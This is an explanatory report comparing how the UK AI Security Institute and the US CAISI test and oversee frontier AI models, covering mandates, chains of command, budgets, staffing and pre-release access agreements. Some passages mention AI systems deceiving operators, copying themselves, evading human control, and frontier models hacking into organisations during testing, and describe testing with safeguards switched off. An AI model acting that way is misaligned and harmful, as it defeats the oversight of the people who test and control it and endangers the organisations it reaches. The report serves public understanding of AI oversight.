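# How the United States and the United Kingdom Oversee Frontier AI

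## The two institutes: origins, mandates and place in government

Governments oversee frontier AI by finding out what the most capable AI systems can do and limiting the harm they might cause. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in central government, does most of this work. In the United States, several agencies share it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models and writes voluntary guidance. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to warrant government review before release.

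AISI and CAISI both date from the first days of November 2023, and each began as an "AI Safety Institute". In 2025 their governments dropped the word "safety" from both names. The institutes have since become less alike, partly because ministers told them to study different things and partly because they take orders from different people.

### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a letter. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on enormous quantities of data rather than programming in each ability. They find out what a model can do largely by trying it, and the results can surprise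 them. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned out to be able to find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic had not intended to build a hacking tool, and that it held back the public release while about 150 cyber defence organisations worked with a preview.

An evaluation is an organised way of trying a model out. The British government's founding paper for AISI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties". In practice that covers a few quite different activities, which Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, described from AISI's own work:

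- An automated benchmark fires hundreds of questions at the model and gives a quick reading of its abilities.
- In red-teaming, a specialist in some threat sits down with the model and works through realistic scenarios in depth.
- A human uplift study resembles a clinical trial. Testers recruit ordinary users, novices for instance, let them use the AI on a potentially harmful task, and measure whether it gives them a boost.

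The uplift study is the slowest of these, but it comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, which is whether a model gives a beginner practical help with a dangerous subject. A model could be trained on every textbook on the subject and still not provide that help.

All of these methods can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but they cannot rule it out. When a model fails a test, the tester may have prompted it poorly, and a more skilled user might get the result a week later. In 2023 the department called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and warned that evaluations might never establish the limits of what a system can do. Ilott and Leung were equally blunt that AISI's tests are not safety certificates. A pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test by an outside body before the developer releases the model, can therefore give early warning of danger but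 cannot establish that the model is safe.

In 2023 developers were already testing their own models, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that the government should also do so because the companies followed no common standard. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the firms that had built them, which had products to sell, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also require classified information, such as those that judge whether a model would really help somebody build a weapon. Embarrassment played a part too, because ChatGPT had caught ministers off guard. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The new institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

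The argument about secrets has held up best, because no company or university can take the state's place there. The argument about independence is weaker, because a tester with nothing to sell still needs the developer to hand over the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make anyone do so.

### November 2023

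The British institute began as a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in the spring of 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak turned it into a permanent institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

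Donelan's department gave the institute three jobs. It was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the evaluations the department listed four priorities:

- "Dual-use" capabilities, meaning abilities that would also serve a criminal or an attacker, such as help with hacking, biology, chemistry or mass disinformation.
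- Effects on society, including manipulation, damage to democracy, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- The strength of the safeguards that developers put around their models.
- Loss of control, for example through a system that deceives its operators, copies itself, or adapts when humans try to intervene.

The same paper specified that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it would not declare any system safe or bear responsibility for decisions to release one.

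The US effort began on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can draw on powers that Congress has already granted, but it is not a statute, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside Commerce, to write guidelines for testing AI.

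On 1 November, while in London for the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute at NIST. The institute, which the order itself had not created, would carry out the department's share of the work under the order. Its first assignments were to produce standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments in which researchers could study new risks and known harms.

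The choice of NIST shaped what followed, because NIST is a scientific agency with no tradition of inspection, and industry mostly follows its standards by choice. The companies' cooperation was also voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that under Biden the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new body and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In both the United States and the United Kingdom, the testers therefore began as scientists who relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The only compulsory element in either country was the reporting duty in Biden's order.

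Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The institute survived because the Department of Commerce had created it and had not yet decided what to do with it.

### What the renamings changed

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), to address crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle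 said the institute's work would otherwise stay the same.

A comparison of AISI's documents mostly bears Kyle out. In a description of its work from the middle of 2026, the AI Security Institute gives seven examples of research areas:

- cyber misuse
- safeguards
- alignment, or how reliably systems behave as intended
- control, or how to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, which includes self-copying and evading human control
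- human influence
- societal resilience

Bias and discrimination no longer appear. These are only examples, so the omission would prove little on its own, but it fits what Kyle announced. Manipulation and persuasion remain under "human influence". Loss of control, one of four priorities in 2023, now spans three of the seven. Under the "security" label, AISI therefore still covers the more speculative dangers as well as hackers and terrorists.

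The mention of freedom of speech is odd because AISI's four evaluation priorities of 2023 did not include it by name. The closest topics were disinformation and trust in institutions. Kyle may have had a foreign audience in mind. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked both "ideological bias" in AI and the preoccupation with AI safety. AISI wanted to keep its access to American models, which gave it reason to stay out of that dispute.

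The American renaming came on 3 June 2025 and went further. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a complaint that censorship and regulation had for too long passed as national security. Lutnick's statement made CAISI the main point of contact in government for AI companies that want their systems tested, and set it roughly these tasks:

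- **Standards.** Develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems together with the rest of NIST, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- **National security.** Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", with cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the examples.
- **Foreign models.** Assess the AI systems of adversaries, how widely people adopt them, and whether they carry security holes, hidden backdoors or foreign influence.
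- **Diplomacy.** Represent American interests abroad and guard against what Lutnick called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The last two have no counterpart in AISI's founding paper. They make CAISI partly an instrument of competition with China and partly an advocate for American firms, which is awkward to combine with testing those firms' products. The list no longer includes standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and Lutnick's examples do not include loss of control. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The US thus tests only foreign models on matters of free speech, while Britain told its institute to leave the subject alone.

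The US AI Safety Institute's turn towards security began under Biden. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum directing the institute to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In their 2025 statement, Trump's officials cut most of the rest of its mandate.

By October 2026 the administration was calling the center by another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST has retitled its general web page on AI to match, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) now uses the new term to describe the agency's work, though the description is general enough to fit almost any technology, covering research, testing, standards and best practices. The center did most of its work as CAISI, which remains the more convenient name.

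### The American chain of command

CAISI is formally part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. The head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director.

In practice, a second reporting line now runs to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier. Similarly, two former officials told the Associated Press in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI staff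 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These accounts rest on anonymous sources and differ in detail, but they agree on the direction. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Critics quoted in the same story fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think a small office might gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president, and both groups could be right.

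Trump set up a separate system for cyber risk, alongside CAISI, with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government early access to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, has the central role, and its director formally decides which models count as covered. Accounts differ on who builds the test behind that decision. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the Office of Science and Technology Policy, NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others have 60 days to build it. Breaking Defense, however, quotes the order as directing the NSA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process", in consultation with other agencies. The quotation is the better evidence, and the Federation of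 American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) supports it, objecting that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, suggests that by late August the agency wanted access to more models than it had been allotted.

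The Commerce Secretary assists with the classified benchmark "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" (NIST). Washington Technology could not find that phrase in the first draft. Someone evidently wanted NIST's civilian scientists involved, though the NSA kept the final say.

The Treasury runs a voluntary clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate, which is an unusual role for a finance ministry. The NSA, ONCD, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security support the Treasury in this work.

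**CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and protects civilian government networks. It advises on the benchmark and supports the clearinghouse. The order also called for a binding directive, CISA's usual instrument, within 30 days to secure federal civilian networks. It called for wider access to frontier models for defenders such as hospitals, banks, utilities and local governments.

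**ONCD** has a modest role in the order, as one of the bodies supporting the Treasury. Its influence comes from Cairncross, who reportedly helps run CAISI.

The division of labour leaves a gap. Because the NSA's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to somebody growing a pathogen would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI remains responsible for biological and chemical risks, but it can only ask developers for access under voluntary agreements.

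### The British chain of command

For most of its existence, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished DSIT soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026, and the department is now being wound down. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the three departments taking over its work: the Cabinet Office, an expanded business department, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

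The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named a more specific destination, the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's own staff at No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

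Neither gives a date for the transfer. The footer of AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November, but this is probably out of date, because the Cabinet Office was announcing senior appointments at AISI by September. AISI now appears to answer to the Cabinet Office, and within it to the prime minister's office, although the government has not published a completion date.

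Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks publicly for AISI and attends Cabinet. Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) compares the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because its child labour laws had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison overstates AISI's powers in one respect, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and AISI has no equivalent right. Narayan also gave AISI "a significant role" in shaping international understanding of technical standards, which extends its remit slightly into work that NIST does in the United States.

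The July announcements put AISI in the same office as the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, but not under the Taskforce's command. The Taskforce, which is unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, has a remit to drive the government's AI strategy, spread the use of AI through public services and promote growth. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

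The two bodies still have close personal ties. Ollie Ilott, AISI's director in its first year, now leads the Taskforce's staff, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung is both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This puts the people who look for dangers in AI close to the people whose job is to increase its use. But DSIT had also housed both missions, and until September Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI has always been close to No. 10, and in November its directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

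The NCSC is outside this line. It is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and GCHQ comes under the Foreign Secretary. AISI and the NCSC are partners, and neither commands the other. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the two would work with DCMS, which now has the minister for cyber security, on ways to contain and respond to AI agents that get out of control. Muncaster (2026) notes in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that this followed several cases in which frontier models had hacked into organisations during testing. A serious incident of that kind would therefore involve three bodies under three ministers, and the announcement left open which of them would take charge.

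Britain has no equivalent of the NSA's power to label a model. AISI, a civilian institute, runs the tests. GCHQ lends it expertise and sometimes staff, and AISI's interim director in mid-2026 had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | AISI | CAISI |
| Origin | Frontier AI Taskforce; Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Commerce Department, to carry out Executive Order 14110, November 2023 |
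| Names | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI by October 2026 |
| Gone from the mandate since 2023 | Bias and discrimination | Authentication of AI-generated content; general safety research |
| New in the mandate since 2023 | Criminal misuse; a part in international technical standards | Adversaries' models; opposition to foreign regulation |
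| Formal parent | Cabinet Office (DSIT until the 2026 reorganisation) | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Link to the head of government | Same office as the prime minister's staff | Informal reporting to the White House, according to former officials |
| Part played by signals intelligence | GCHQ's NCSC is a partner | The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models |

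## Budgets, staff and leadership

For the year to September 2026, Britain budgeted roughly six to eight times as much for AISI as the United States did for CAISI, although most of the companies whose models they test are American. By a rough estimate, AISI also has several times as many technical staff. These ratios compare only the two civilian offices and leave out American intelligence agencies, whose spending on AI tests is secret.

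### The British budget

The Foundation Model Taskforce started in 2023 with £100 million and almost no staff. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years add up to the £240 million that ministers had promised in the Spending Review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities* covered the £240 million as part of a £2 billion package for AI. The £60 million a year is 9% less than AISI had in 2025/26, before inflation. DSIT described it as enough to "maintain current operations".

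AISI's website still lists £66 million per financial year. DSIT's table is the better guide because it gives a figure for each year, though the department warned that actual spending might differ.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify which years the money covers. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, but if it had to spend everything in one year, that year's budget would triple.

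The AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through the AI Research Resource (a group of national supercomputers) and a programme to build an even larger machine. That figure is the full value of computing that AISI shares with other researchers, so it shouldn't be added to the institute's budget. The access spares AISI much of the cost of renting chips.

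### The American budget

Congress funds CAISI, which tests frontier models, through NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026). NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

ABC News uses the $10 million figure for CAISI's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gets about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. CAISI received that money across fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the loan adds nothing to the budget after September 2026.

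The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese systems and studies of AI progress. Officials wrote the request before Claude Mythos showed what a frontier model could do to software. In November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported an allocation of $10 million.

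Several people with influence over the budget want it to be larger. Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). He was answering Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to supply the money in a separate bill.

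IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the administration had already given CAISI. A minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do every task would cost $84 million. The White House request would therefore pay for the minimal version. The larger estimate is close to AISI's budget, as might be expected, since IFP checked its staffing assumptions against AISI's.

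The Commerce Department shares responsibility for the shortage with Congress, because it could have moved money to CAISI from NIST's main research account. That account holds roughly $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of it.

### The two budgets on one basis

The US fiscal year 2026 falls half in one British financial year and half in the next, so the comparable British figure is £63 million, the average of £66 million and £60 million. The table converts pounds at $1.34, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million.

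| | AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to September 2026, appropriation only | £63m ($84m) | $10m | 8.4 to 1 |
| Same period, with the federal loan | £63m ($84m) | $15m | 5.6 to 1 |
| October 2026 to September 2027, if Congress grants the request | £60m ($80m), before the extra £120m | $27m | 3 to 1 |
| Technical staff, 2026 | More than 100 | 19 to 30 (estimate) | About 3 to 5 to 1 |

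ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which matches the first row. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure looks too high, because British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending about $7 trillion, which would put the equivalent nearer $350 million.

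The larger problem with all these ratios is that CAISI's $10 million budget leaves out other agencies' work. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the center to coordinate its evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, all of which pay for their own work. The budget also leaves out everything that Executive Order 14409 assigned to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA.

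AISI's budget also leaves out some spending, because GCHQ pays for its own experts. The American budget probably leaves out more, because the NSA runs its own testing system, whereas GCHQ is a partner in AISI's tests. The United States may well spend more than Britain in total on testing frontier models, though it spends much less on unclassified testing.

### Staff, pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute had hired 23 researchers by February 2024. It had more than 30 by May, when it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit near the AI companies. By the middle of 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations staff.

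ABC News calls CAISI "tiny" but does not give a headcount, though one can be estimated from IFP's cost model. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds 10% for overheads and then another 18% for contracts, grants and computing. On those assumptions, $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33. IFP also expects one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which leaves 19 to 30 technical staff across the two budgets. The real number could be higher, since IFP assumes salaries at the top of the normal federal scale and other agencies can lend staff for free.

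The American institute was little more than a year old when the staff cuts of 2025 hit it. In February the new administration prepared to dismiss about 500 probationary employees at NIST, who were in their first year or two of a federal job. Probationary employees have the weakest job protection, and a new institute is bound to have many of them. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer, but the threat alone gave staff with offers from AI companies a good reason to leave. ABC News reports departures from the center but doesn't say how many.

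Neither government can match what those companies pay. According to IFP, the normal federal pay scale in Washington tops out at $195,200. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the limit at around $250,000, probably because it counts the special grades for senior scientists. It describes even that as a fraction of what an average AI specialist earns in industry.

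In 2025, AISI advertised research jobs paying up to £145,000 (about $194,000), almost exactly the top of the normal American scale. About half of that was a "technical talent allowance", which lets AISI pay researchers more than the ordinary civil service salary for their grade.

Higher pay therefore cannot explain why AISI has recruited more people. Hiring rules may partly explain it. British law requires departments to fill civil service posts on merit through open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the requirement, can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay, citing the Commission's account of urgent and specialist recruitment. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute criticizes American federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic.

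NIST has a special authority to hire critical technical experts more quickly. A Senate bill would extend it to 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). This suggests that CAISI's main difficulty is money, since the authority is of limited use to an office that can afford perhaps 30 people.

AISI's size creates a problem, because ministers keep giving it new tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for example by turning the institute into a research funder. AISI is already partly a research funder, with more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

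### Who has run them

AISI has had three directors in about three years. The first, Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was still in charge in July 2025, when other countries' institutes elected him chair of their international network (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). That autumn he moved to a more senior post in DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the choice as a sign that AISI's focus on national security would last.

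Beaumont went back to GCHQ after about a year. Henry de Zoete succeeded him in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work on both the Bletchley Park summit and AISI, which he helped to create (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). He had also founded a company that helped people with their household bills.

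His politics make it more surprising that a Labour government put him in charge of AISI. He had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and then been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

There has been more continuity in the posts just below the director. *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of the new chief strategy officer, shows that he worked on AI safety for the taskforce in 2023 and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, although UKTN presented him as an arrival from DSIT. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell were both signing as directors.

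AISI's largest loss was Jade Leung, who gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office attributed her decision to personal circumstances. Since August 2025 she had split her time between AISI and advising the prime minister.

The American post has been much less stable. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, served for about a year and resigned soon after Trump's inauguration. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and changed its mind within days. Accounts of what happened differ:

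- ABC News reports that the department hired Burns and then fired him.
- The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.
- Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the paperwork.

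A Commerce official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve". This fits the third account best, but an official might also say it after firing someone.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall left in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to CyberScoop but did not explain it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* described him as the second director to resign in three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since run the center as well.

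It is hard to separate the effect of this turnover from everything else that happened to CAISI in 2026. The center stopped publishing its test results, but Fall's departure cannot have been the cause. In June, while Fall was still director, the Republican senator Ted Budd was already asking about reports of an order to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). There is better evidence of trouble between the White House and the Commerce Department, which oversee the center. According to Reuters, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the department for the plan to move three of CAISI's senior people. CAISI had no permanent director, so it had nobody whose only job was to argue against losing them.

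### Moving between the companies and the testers

Many of the people who test frontier models for governments used to work for the companies that build them. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Testers with these ties may be too lenient with former colleagues, or with a company they would like to work for next. Some may also own shares in a company whose model they are testing.

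Supporters of hiring from AI companies usually argue that few people know how to test a frontier model well, and that most of them learned inside those companies. A government that refused to hire them would again have to rely on the developers' own results. AISI lists its staff's industry experience among its strengths.

Both countries also have rules on conflicts of interest. American criminal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, and British civil servants may need permission to take certain outside jobs. These rules can deal with shares and job offers, but they do little about a tester who has come to see risk the way a former employer does.

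On balance, the reply is persuasive for AISI in its current form. The institute has no say over releases, so a tester who is friendly towards developers can do fairly little to favour them. The concern would be more serious if Parliament gave AISI the power to block a model.

Money from the companies deserves at least as much attention as their former employees. OpenAI, whose products CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the office more funding and support, ABC News reports. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and partnerships at NIST, including at CAISI, while public money covered the core work. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for using their models to the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Treasury announced alongside AISI's £120 million.

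## How each government gets to see models before release

No British or American law requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. Britain's AISI relies on the industry's public promises and on agreements with individual companies. In the United States, a developer may share a model with CAISI under a similar agreement, share it with the NSA and several other agencies under Executive Order 14409, or do both.

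### Promises and agreements in Britain

In June 2023, before AISI existed, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a group of governments and most of the leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. They didn't settle how early a company should share a model, or what would happen if it refused.

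Some companies were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given AISI a model before releasing it, and that Google DeepMind was the exception. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

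Sixteen companies made further promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each agreed to assess its frontier models before deploying them and to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The commitments are weaker on outside testing. Companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by their home governments or by other bodies that those governments think suitable. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so on a strict reading the commitments cover testing by AISI only if the US government thinks it suitable. This mattered little while the two institutes worked closely together, but Britain temporarily lost access to some American models in 2026.

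The British government has also signed memoranda with individual developers, including Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These memoranda are not legally binding, and they cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services. OpenAI's includes a programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind made a separate agreement with AISI to share models, data and ideas for joint safety research.

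The government has not published the terms on which AISI tests particular models, so the best descriptions of its access come from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI explained what it had given AISI for tests of its protections against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals
- internal details of its safety policies
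- the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger

This is much more access than a customer gets. A tester with only the public product may learn that the model refuses to help with an attack, but not whether it could help if somebody got around the refusal. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

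AISI set out the rest of its procedure in February 2024. It chooses which systems to test based on how much harm it thinks they could do and how easily people can get them. It keeps the details of its tests secret so that developers cannot prepare a model for them. Afterwards it gives the developer feedback and publishes some of the results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that would endanger national security. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model.

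### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company promised to share its major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute, working with its British counterpart, would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The research service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out several frontier developers.

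In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit new instructions from Howard Lutnick. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

Under these agreements, the developer gives CAISI a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they regularly send comments through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, for questions that CAISI's staff cannot discuss on an ordinary network. NIST gives no minimum or maximum period for this process and describes any resulting product changes as voluntary.

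A good test result does not protect a company from later government action. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had helped test its Fable 5 model and explicitly approved its release, days before forcing Anthropic to withdraw it in June 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the second American route. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for sharing models that pass the test's threshold.

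The text gives the job of building the test jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Press accounts had differed on who would do this. The three agencies must consult ONCD, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The NSA's director then makes the final decision, but the order is unclear about what that decision covers. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and leaves "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this gives the director power over the threshold but not necessarily over each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as including the final decision on whether a model is covered. The difference is probably small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models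 will cross it.

For a developer, the procedure has three steps, all of them optional:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

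The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for the partners' early access and no minimum for the government's, so a developer that offered the government one week would still comply.

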